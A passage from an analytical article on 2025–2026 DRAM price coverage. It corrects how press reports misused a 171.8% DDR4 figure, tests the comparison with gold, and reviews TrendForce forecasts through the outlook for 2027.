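Ngo credited the gold comparison to another technology site, TechSpot, which must therefore have made it by 8 January 2026. TechSpot was probably not the first, because TweakTown had already found the comparison in the Commercial Times. TechSpot's *Memory prices have erased 20 years of progress in a single year* (2026), published on 9 August, contains neither the 171.8% figure nor a comparison with gold. It covers charts by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, which show memory prices back at 2007 levels, and cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that prices had risen more than 400% since the start of 2024.

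By then, even the DDR4 8Gb chip's price had risen by far more than 171.8%. The price in Notebookcheck's report was $25, which was 339% above the August 2025 level.

### How the wording changed

Tom's Hardware, Slashdot, TweakTown, Fudzilla and Ngo all applied the figure to DRAM contract prices in general, and none mentioned the DDR4 8Gb chip. If the newspaper's article named a product, the English versions of the story left it out. An opinion piece, *DRAM prices are spiking, but I don't trust the industry's reasons why* (2025), used the phrase "overall DRAM contract prices". The word "overall" rules out a reference to a single benchmark chip, which "DRAM contract prices" alone would allow.

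Other writers left out the word "contract". TechPowerUp wrote that "DRAM prices" had surged, without saying which quarter the figure covered. Tom's Hardware did the same in a later story, *Bewildered enthusiasts decry memory price increases of 100 percent or more*, which reported that DRAM prices had risen 171.8% and that customers were starting to notice. Those customers were people buying memory kits from online shops, who don't pay contract prices.

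| Report | Source credited | What had risen | Quarter given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, first story | Commercial Times | DRAM contract prices | Yes |
| Slashdot | Tom's Hardware | DRAM contract prices | Yes |
| TweakTown | Commercial Times | DRAM contract prices | Yes |
| Fudzilla | Commercial Times | DRAM contract prices | No |
| *DRAM Prices Surge 172% YoY with No Signs of Slowing Down* | Commercial Times | DRAM prices | No |
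| Tom's Hardware, later story | Unnamed reports | DRAM prices | No |
| Ngo | TrendForce | DRAM contract prices | Yes |

Some coverage also linked the number to DDR5. TweakTown's headline paired it with a doubling of DDR5 costs. VietNamNet's *RAM prices outpace gold as global chip market plunges into chaos* reported a 171.8% rise "within just a year", then cited a 64GB DDR5 kit selling for more than $500. Both stories were right that DDR5 kits had become expensive by then, but TrendForce had reported only a moderate rise in DDR5 contract prices for the third quarter of 2025. Readers could easily have concluded that DDR5 prices had risen 171.8%.

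TweakTown made a smaller mistake about DDR5. It put the contract price of "16GB" DDR5 memory at $7–8 in September and $13 in its November story. These must be prices for a 16Gb chip, because a 16GB module needs eight of them and the Asia Business Daily's *DRAM 'Panic Buying'... Samsung Also Postpones Price Negotiations* gives an average spot price of $16.125 for a single chip on 4 November. TweakTown called the change a 60% increase, which is roughly right if the price started at $8, but the increase from $7 would be 86%.

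The $13 may not have been a true contract price either. According to TrendForce, buyers and suppliers closed very few deals in October 2025, and Samsung had largely stopped making contract offers. The $13 could have been a seller's quote or a spot price mislabeled as a contract price.

A second figure of 172%, which appeared in January 2026, makes contract and spot prices even easier to confuse. Club386's *DDR4 RAM prices quadruple, as spot cost soars by 172%* (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs analysis, again by way of the Commercial Times, that DDR4 spot prices were up to 172% higher than contract prices. This is a gap between two prices on the same date. If the contract price is $10 and the spot price is $27.20, the gap is 172% even if neither price has changed for a year. Club386 explained this correctly in the article, but "soars by 172%" in the headline sounds like an increase over time.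 Both figures concern DDR4, came through the same newspaper and round to 172%, so a search for one is likely to turn up the other.

Headlines still confused different measures of the DRAM market after the 171.8% figure had gone out of date. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* put a "369% year-over-year surge" in its headline, but 369% was the research firm Counterpoint's estimate of growth in DRAM revenue, not price. The mistake made little difference because shipments had grown only about 4%, which implies that the average price rose roughly 351% (4.69 / 1.04 ≈ 4.51).

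### Fourth-quarter increases as an explanation for the third quarter

Tom's Hardware explained the 171.8% rise by citing price increases it had already covered. In September it had reported increases of 15–20% for DRAM and NAND, and in late October increases of up to 50%, when buyers had expected 30%. It wrote that these increases "and more" had compounded into the yearly figure.

But these increases were for the fourth quarter, which began on 1 October, so they could not have raised the average for July to September. Tom's Hardware gave the fourth quarter as the date for the 50% increase. *Memory prices surged in 4Q25, defying seasonal trends as AI drives demand* (NewMaxx, 2025), a summary of a report by the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, gave the same quarter for the 15–20% increase. The summary may have caused some of the confusion, because it used the past tense on 17 September, two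 weeks before the quarter started. That month The Asia Business Daily reported that Samsung had told major customers it intended to raise DRAM prices by up to 30%, also in the fourth quarter.

The increases look like successive estimates for a single quarter, each replacing the one before, so they shouldn't be compounded. Even if they were, the two largest possible rises (1.20 × 1.50) would give an 80% increase, less than half of the one Tom's Hardware was trying to explain.

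Fudzilla repeated the explanation but wrote that the increases had "culminated" in a 171.8% rise as the market headed into the festive season, which suggests a price in November rather than the third quarter. The contract price of the DDR4 8Gb chip had already reached $7.00 in October, 312% above its price in October 2024. Readers who took 171.8% as current therefore had a number that was too low for this chip and probably much too high for almost any other DRAM bought on contract.

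The FPS Review's headline called 171% a "record" yearly level. It is unclear which record this meant, but the same chip's price in September alone was 271% higher than a year earlier.

### Whether DRAM outpaced gold

Gold averaged $2,474.30 an ounce in the third quarter of 2024 and $3,456.50 in the third quarter of 2025, according to the World Gold Council's *Gold Demand Trends Q3 2025* (2025). The council, an industry body, uses London's afternoon benchmark price. The rise is 39.7%, which the council rounds to 40%. The 171.8% rise for the DDR4 8Gb chip is also based on quarterly averages, so the comparison is fair, and it shows that the chip's price rose more than four times as fast as gold's.

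Its lead over gold was very recent, though. The table sets the council's gold prices beside the chip's average contract price for each quarter.

| Quarter | Gold, per ounce | Change since Q3 2024 | DDR4 8Gb chip | Change since Q3 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | $2,474 | – | $1.95 | – |
| Q4 2024 | $2,663 | +8% | $1.47 | −25% |
| Q1 2025 | $2,860 | +16% | $1.35 | −31% |
| Q2 2025 | $3,280 | +33% | $2.12 | +9% |
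| Q3 2025 | $3,457 | +40% | $5.30 | +172% |

Gold rose in every quarter, but the chip lost almost a third of its price over the winter and was still well behind gold in the second quarter of 2025. The same headline comparison three months earlier would have shown gold outpacing DRAM.

Gold almost certainly rose faster than conventional DRAM as a whole. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts imply that conventional DRAM prices rose by at most 11% over the year. Only the most generous adjustment for forecasting errors, which gives 42%, puts DRAM's rise just above gold's.

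With HBM included, it is unclear whether DRAM prices rose faster than gold. Gold's 40% rise falls within the 22–46% range that the forecasts imply for all DRAM. Industry revenue is also inconclusive. Based on total revenue, the average DRAM price rose faster than gold only if shipments grew by less than about 14%. Based on the revenue of the three largest makers, the limit is about 7%, which would be hard to meet given how strongly shipments grew in the middle of 2025.

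Later comparisons with gold used other products, so they don't support the original comparison. Pham and Hue (2026), in *Shock RAM price surge weighs on Vietnam’s tech device distributors*, reported that a 16GB DDR5 module in Vietnamese shops had gone from about 1.7 million dong to more than 5.4 million in six months, a larger rise than gold's. That rise, about 218%, was in the retail price of DDR5 and came mostly after the third quarter of 2025.

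### The mistaken 88% rise in gold

GamingLatest's forum post *DRAM prices have exploded over the past year* (2025) put gold's rise much higher, at 88%, from $1,246 to $2,350 an ounce. The percentage follows from the two prices, but both are wrong for the period. Gold averaged almost twice $1,246 in the third quarter of 2024, and even the post's later price is below that quarter's average.

The post also described DRAM's rise as more than double gold's, but 171% is slightly less than double the 88% it gave for gold. The correct gold figure is lower, so the post greatly overstated gold's rise that year and understated the gap between the two.

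### Why a faster rise says little about value

Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the price of a DDR4 8Gb chip rose by $3.35 and the price of an ounce of gold rose by $982. Percentages make these price movements comparable, but they depend heavily on the starting prices, and the chip's price started in a slump. From the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025, the chip's price rose only 29%, less than gold's rose in the last of those four years.

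Fudzilla's headline described DRAM as passing "the price of gold", which turned the growth rate into a price level. Slashdot's "DRAM Costs Surge Past Gold" can be read the same way. Gold is priced by weight, and by weight DRAM was much cheaper. South Korean DRAM exports averaged roughly $18 a gram in August 2025, while gold averaged about $111 a gram that quarter.

A reader commenting under the Tom's Hardware story objected that memory, unlike gold, loses its value within two generations. This is clearly right over long periods. Under the Slashdot story, one reader complained of paying $200 for a 32GB DDR4 module, and another remembered paying $200 for 32 kilobytes. The price per byte fell by a factor of about a million between the two purchases, before adjusting for inflation.

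Recycled gold, by contrast, competes with newly mined gold. It made up 344 of the 1,313 tonnes supplied in the third quarter of 2025, or 26%, according to the World Gold Council. People also buy much of their gold to keep it. Investors in bars, coins and gold funds bought 537 tonnes that quarter and central banks bought 220, while technology companies used 82. As the price rose, investment demand grew 47% from a year earlier and jewellery buyers bought 19% less.

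Memory buyers mostly want to use the chips. Once customers redesign or retire the products that need DDR4, they have no reason to pay a premium for it. Unlike the value of gold, the value of a DDR4 stockpile therefore depends on how long the old equipment stays in use.

Obsolescence matters less over a single year, and GamingLatest had a point when it called RAM the better investment of 2025. Anyone who bought DDR4 chips at the average contract price in the third quarter of 2024 and sold them at the average a year later would have earned a much higher return than on gold. But only large buyers can get contract prices, and most of them need the chips for their own products. An ordinary investor would have had to buy finished kits from a shop, then find people willing to pay nearly as much for second-hand memory as shops were charging for new kits.

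### The comparison by weight in August 2026

In August 2026 the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz compared DRAM with gold again, using South Korea's export prices, according to TrendForce's summary of the report. The export price of DRAM, excluding modules, was 12.5 times its low of three years and seven months earlier, while gold was 2.4 times its price at the time of that low. A kilogram of Korean DRAM was worth about 620 grams of gold, or 41.7 kilograms of silver.

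红茶 (2026), in *DRAM价格直逼黄金*, a Chinese report whose title means that DRAM is closing in on gold, gives the prices behind the comparison. Gold cost about $4,620 a troy ounce, which is 31.1 grams, and DRAM exports averaged $92,183 a kilogram:

$4,620 / 31.1 = $148.5 per gram of gold

$92,183 / $148.5 = about 620 grams

The price rose from a low of about $7,400 a kilogram to $92,183, which is 12.5 times the low and an increase of about 1,150%. The Chinese wording can be read as an increase *of* 12.5 times, which would make the price 13.5 times the low, but the two prices don't match that reading.

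Chosun Biz measured both prices from DRAM's lowest point, the starting date most favorable to DRAM. DRAM also rose far more than gold from a more ordinary starting date. Its export price rose 401% in the year to August 2026, while gold at $4,620 was about 34% above its average for the third quarter of 2025. A kilogram of exported DRAM was worth about 120 grams of gold at the low, roughly 165 grams in August 2025 and 620 grams in August 2026. So most of the gain against gold came after the period that the 171.8% figure covers.

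This comparison covers price levels as well as growth, which makes it more informative than the one from November 2025. Its weakness is that it averages by weight, although the value per gram varies widely from chip to chip. In June 2026 the Seoul Economic Daily, as relayed by TrendForce, calculated that a server-grade DDR5 16Gb chip with a contract price of $42 and a weight of roughly 0.2 grams was worth about 315,000 won a gram, compared with 220,000 won for pure gold. That chip was therefore worth 43% more than gold by weight, two months before Chosun Biz put the average DRAM export at 62% of gold's price.

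The two results don't conflict, because one is for an expensive product and the other is for all the DRAM chips South Korea exported. The claim that "DRAM is worth more than gold" can therefore be true or false in the same summer, depending on the chip.

Comparisons with property are even looser. Ngo quoted an industry insider who said that 100 256GB server modules, at more than 40,000 yuan each, would cost more than quite a few homes in Shanghai. The total of more than 4 million yuan is correct, but the comparison depends on choosing 100 modules. 红茶 calculated that a home in Beijing or Shanghai would cost as much as nine kilograms of DRAM, and a 100-square-metre home at the median price across 100 Chinese cities as much as about 1.56 kilograms.

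## Forecasts made in late 2025 and what prices did next

Forecasts in late 2025 that DRAM prices would keep rising were right, but most of the numerical forecasts were too low. By the third quarter of 2026, the average price of all DRAM was about four and a half times its level a year earlier. The price of the DDR4 8Gb chip had risen by nearly the same multiple, so it was no longer rising much faster than the average.

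### The ADATA chairman's forecast

Some forecasts appeared alongside the 171.8% figure. Simon Chen (also written Chen Libai), chairman of the Taiwanese company ADATA, said that a DRAM bull market would begin in the fourth quarter of 2025 and a severe shortage would follow in 2026.

Both parts of the forecast came true. The first was easy to predict, because the fourth quarter was already a month old when the figure appeared in the news, and TrendForce had just raised its own forecast for it. The second was less certain, because as recently as July 2025 TrendForce had said that server DRAM prices could fall by the end of the year. By February 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) described supply gaps at cloud providers, server makers and PC makers. Even large PC makers with secured allocations were running down their stocks.

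ADATA sells memory modules, so it gains when buyers expect a shortage, because customers order sooner and the chips it already holds become more valuable. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was NT$64.27 billion, more than the NT$53.04 billion for all of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Memory Rally Extends as ADATA Reportedly Sees Q3 DRAM Prices Up 20-30%* (2026). Chen therefore had a reason to predict a shortage whether or not one was likely, so his forecast was weak evidence at the time.

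In July 2026 Chen said memory makers had notified customers of a further 20–30% rise in contract prices for the third quarter, while TrendForce was forecasting 13–18%. The article called the two outlooks broadly aligned, although the ranges don't overlap. Both could be right, because a module maker like ADATA probably gets worse terms than a cloud provider with a multi-year contract.

### TrendForce's quarterly forecasts

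On 29 October 2025, TrendForce raised its fourth-quarter forecast for the increase in conventional DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23% and said it would probably raise it again. It first forecast a 55–60% increase for the first quarter of 2026, then revised this to 90–95% in February. Prices rose about 93–98% that quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* reported that TrendForce forecast a further 58–63% increase for the second quarter.

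The table compares these forecasts with the available results for each quarter. TrendForce's public reports show how much contract prices actually changed only for the first quarter of 2026, so revenue growth is used as a rough check for the other quarters. Second-quarter revenue is calculated from the third quarter's total and its growth rate.

| Quarter | Forecast for conventional DRAM contract prices | Reported price change | Revenue of all DRAM makers |
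|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +8–13%, then +18–23% | – | $53.6 billion (+29%) |
| Q1 2026 | +55–60%, then +90–95% | +93–98% | $97.0 billion (+81%) |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | – | About $155 billion (+59%) |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | – | $192.6 billion (+24.5%) |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | – | – |

The early forecasts were far too low. The first forecasts for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 compound to a 67–81% rise over the half-year, while the revised fourth-quarter forecast and the first-quarter outcome compound to 128–144%. A PC maker that budgeted from the first forecasts would have planned for only a little over half of the increase.

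Even the revised forecast for the fourth quarter of 2025 was probably too low for servers. TrendForce later estimated that server DRAM contract prices rose 64% over the second half of 2025. If its third-quarter forecast of 3–8% was right, server prices rose 52–59% in the fourth quarter. Total DRAM revenue grew by only 29%, so either prices for other products rose much less or makers shipped fewer bits.

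The second-quarter forecast seems to have been about right. In the first quarter, revenue grew less than conventional contract prices, partly because HBM was getting cheaper. If that happened again in the second quarter, conventional prices rose by at least 59%. If makers also shipped many more bits, the rise was smaller.

The third-quarter forecast may have been slightly low. Evertiq attributes that quarter's 24.5% revenue growth mainly to contract prices, which rose because North American cloud providers ordered extra server modules after signing multi-year agreements. Sozinov reports in Notebookcheck that TrendForce also raised its third-quarter forecast for PC DRAM from 15–20% to 18–23%.

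From October 2025 on, TrendForce's errors were mostly in one direction, whereas the year before they had been in both. Its revisions have since become much smaller. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported a fourth-quarter forecast of 10–15% at the start of October 2026, which was unchanged two months later.

### The forecast that HBM prices would fall

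In an October 2025 release, TrendForce also predicted that HBM contract prices would begin to fall year over year in 2026. The three big makers were competing harder to sell HBM3e, and buyers already had ample stocks of it.

The forecast was right in the first quarter of 2026, when declining HBM contract prices held back SK hynix's average selling price. The rest of the year is harder to judge because makers began shipping HBM4, the successor to HBM3e. Larger HBM4 shipments raised Samsung's average price in the third quarter, and TrendForce's fourth-quarter forecast is higher with HBM included than without it. The average price of all HBM could therefore rise in 2026 even if every HBM3e contract became cheaper, and TrendForce has not published a full-year figure that separates HBM3e from HBM4.

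HBM did become much cheaper relative to other DRAM. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e cost more than four times as much as DDR5. In 2026, HBM3e cost roughly $1.50–1.80 per gigabit under long-term agreements, based on the reported discount from the $2,100 spot price of a 36GB product. DDR5 cost $3 per gigabit that September, at a contract price of $48 per chip.

### The DDR4 8Gb chip after September 2025

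The benchmark chip's contract price rose every month from April 2025 to February 2026, paused in March and began rising again in April, according to Sozinov. The September and October 2026 prices below come from ifeng's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026), a Chinese report on DRAMeXchange's data.

| Month | Average contract price | Year-over-year rise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $7.00 | 312% |
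| Turn of the year | About $11.50 | About 750% |
| July 2026 | $24.00 | 515% |
| August 2026 | $25.00 | 339% |
| September 2026 | $26.00 | 313% |
| October 2026 | $27.50 | 293% |

The August 2026 price was about 4.4 times the August 2025 price of $5.70. In November the price rose for the eighth month in a row to another record, but weak PC demand slowed the increase, according to Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026).

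Between July and October 2026, the chip's price kept setting records, but its yearly rise shrank from 515% to 293% because the price had already been climbing steeply in the same months of 2025. The reverse happened in September 2025, when the yearly rise jumped because the price had been falling a year earlier. If the price stayed at $27.50 until July 2027, the yearly rise that month would be only 15%, although the chip would still cost seven times as much as in July 2025.

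### How the rise became general

Only older memory had large price increases in the third quarter of 2025. Two quarters later, TrendForce expected prices for all the main types to rise by similar amounts.

| | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| PC DRAM | +8–13% | More than +100% |
| Server DRAM | +3–8% | About +90% |
| Mobile: LPDDR4X | +38–43% | About +90% |
| Mobile: LPDDR5X | +10–15% | About +90% |

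Cloud providers were the main reason for the higher prices. As AI companies moved from training models to running them for large numbers of users, cloud providers needed more general-purpose servers as well as AI servers. According to Evertiq's June report, their demand therefore widened from HBM3e and LPDDR5X to many sizes of ordinary server module, while makers had very little stock. Because cloud providers accepted the higher prices, other customers had to pay them too to get any supply.

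Memory makers also used what TrendForce called "catch-up pricing", raising the prices of products whose prices had lagged. PC makers' sales were weakening, but memory makers cut shipments to them, so PC makers with small allocations had to pay more or buy from module companies.

The contract price of a 16Gb DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Fortune figures cited by TechRadar. That is about 450%, compared with 271% for the 8Gb DDR4 chip. DDR4 cost 61% more per gigabit than DDR5 in October 2025, but only 8% more by September 2026.

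DRAM revenue, a broader test of the forecasts, was just under $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint. Its growth figures of 369% for revenue and about 4% for shipments imply an average price about 4.5 times that of a year earlier. TrendForce's totals give almost the same revenue growth, 365%. The shipment figure is less certain because TechRadar describes the 4% as a rise "in the quarter", which could mean growth from the previous quarter. But if shipments had grown 20% over the year, the average price would still have been about 3.9 times as high.

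TrendForce's price data suggest a similar multiple. Compounding its revised forecast for the fourth quarter of 2025, the actual change in the first quarter of 2026 and its forecasts for the next two quarters puts conventional DRAM prices in the third quarter of 2026 at 4.1 to 4.7 times their level a year earlier.

HBM can't explain the increase. Its revenue nearly doubled, but total revenue more than quadrupled, so its share fell by more than half. Conventional DRAM therefore probably rose by more than the overall average.

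The DDR4 8Gb chip averaged $25.00 in the third quarter of 2026, 4.7 times its price of $5.30 a year earlier. This rise was a nearly accurate guide to the whole DRAM market in 2026. In 2025, the chip had risen 171.8%, while the average price of all DRAM had risen by less than 53%.

The chip's price is still a poor guide to the *level* of DRAM prices. At $25, the chip cost about $3.13 per gigabit, while Counterpoint's average for all DRAM was $1.90.

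### Why the increases slowed

In July 2026, *Memory price surge begins to cool as consumers hit affordability limit* (Uko, 2026) linked slower price increases to weaker consumer demand and to long-term deals that capped server prices. By December, TrendForce had given similar reasons for its lower fourth-quarter forecast. It said that price ceilings covered nearly half of purchase volumes and that PC and phone makers were close to the limit of what they could absorb.

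A price ceiling slows the rise in the average price but protects only the buyers who have agreed one. If half of all purchases are made at a fixed ceiling and the price of the other half rises by 25% from the same starting point, the average rises by 12.5%, which is within TrendForce's fourth-quarter range. Buyers without an agreement still pay 25% more.

PC makers were probably resisting price increases. According to ifeng, memory makers proposed raising fourth-quarter prices by 15–20%, buyers objected, and large deals stalled. TrendForce still expected PC DRAM prices to rise 13–18% over the quarter. Sozinov reported that TrendForce also expected laptop shipments to fall 10.5% in 2026, but that PC makers were still trying to build more than ten weeks of stock. Some of their summer demand was therefore for memory they did not need yet, and they could cut their orders once those stocks were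 full.

Some Chinese companies had also begun to delay purchases because of the price, according to Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026). Edaily's *중국칩 물량 공세·수요 위축…메모리 의존 높은 韓 수출 비상* (2026) reported that Chinese memory makers were expanding output aggressively, which was slowing price rises, starting with commodity products.

DRAM spot prices had started to slip by late November 2026. The DDR4 8Gb chip averaged $42.71 on 27 November, about 6% below its early September price but still 55% above the October contract price, according to 권 (2026) in iNews24, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*. NAND flash prices had fallen further. The benchmark NAND contract price fell 8% in November, its first fall in 23 months, after spot prices had dropped about 20%, according to Eastmoney's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026). A 20% fall in DRAM spot prices would be a much stronger warning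 than the 6% fall so far.

DRAM contract prices were still rising across several generations. Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026) put DDR5 at about $52 in October, up 4% in a month and the tenth monthly record in a row. It lists the product as "16GB", but at that price it must be a 16Gb chip. DDR4, DDR3 and low-power memory also became more expensive.

### The outlook for 2027

Coverage of the 171.8% figure also included a claim that DRAM prices would rise for four years. Only one of those years has passed, and prices rose throughout it. The makers' statements are mainly about whether memory will stay scarce, which it could do even if prices stop rising before late 2029.

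SK hynix told investors in October 2026 that its DRAM and HBM output was effectively sold out through 2029, counting both signed agreements and volumes it was still negotiating. It had signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Samsung expected the shortage to last through 2028 because new factories take time to build and equip. Both companies benefit if customers believe them, but signed agreements are better evidence than a forecast. The agreements are evidence about volume rather than price, since a price ceiling can keep a customer's price flat for years during a shortage.

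On 18 November 2026, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise more slowly in 2027, by 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together these increases would come to 8–31% over the year, less than the rise forecast for the second quarter of 2026 alone. Counterpoint expected prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

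Less than two weeks earlier, according to TechRadar, a TrendForce report had predicted that DRAM prices would rise faster in the first quarter. That is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 5–10%, down from 10–15% the quarter before. The earlier report may have covered only some products, or TrendForce may have revised its forecast. Some Chinese cloud providers had been cutting their 2027 orders for server DRAM not covered by long-term agreements, although North American providers quickly took up the supply.

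On 25 November TrendForce lowered its forecast for DRAM revenue in 2027 to $1.15 trillion, still 69% more than in 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. Most of that growth would come from price rises that have already happened. The forecast implies 2026 revenue of about $680 billion, including roughly $236 billion in the fourth quarter. If quarterly revenue stayed at that level throughout 2027, the yearly total would still grow by 39%.

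Buyers without long-term agreements may have a harder year than these averages suggest. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. TrendForce expects total shipments to grow, so the sources were probably describing the supply left for smaller customers. ifeng reported a forecast that South Korean makers would produce at least 20% less PC DRAM in 2027, which fits this explanation.

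TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August 2026 that the big cloud providers' capital spending would grow 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It estimated that DRAM and NAND flash would take 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

If cloud providers' total spending was 100 in 2025, it would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. From 2026 to 2027, their spending on memory would more than double, from 93 to 202, while their spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would fall about 9%, from 105 to 95. That seems unlikely to last, since memory is of little use without servers to put it in.

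The August estimate also looks too high compared with TrendForce's November revenue forecasts, which imply that combined DRAM and NAND revenue will grow by about 56% in 2027. Cloud providers could more than double their memory spending only if they accounted for a much larger share of the industry's sales, and PC and phone makers for a smaller one.
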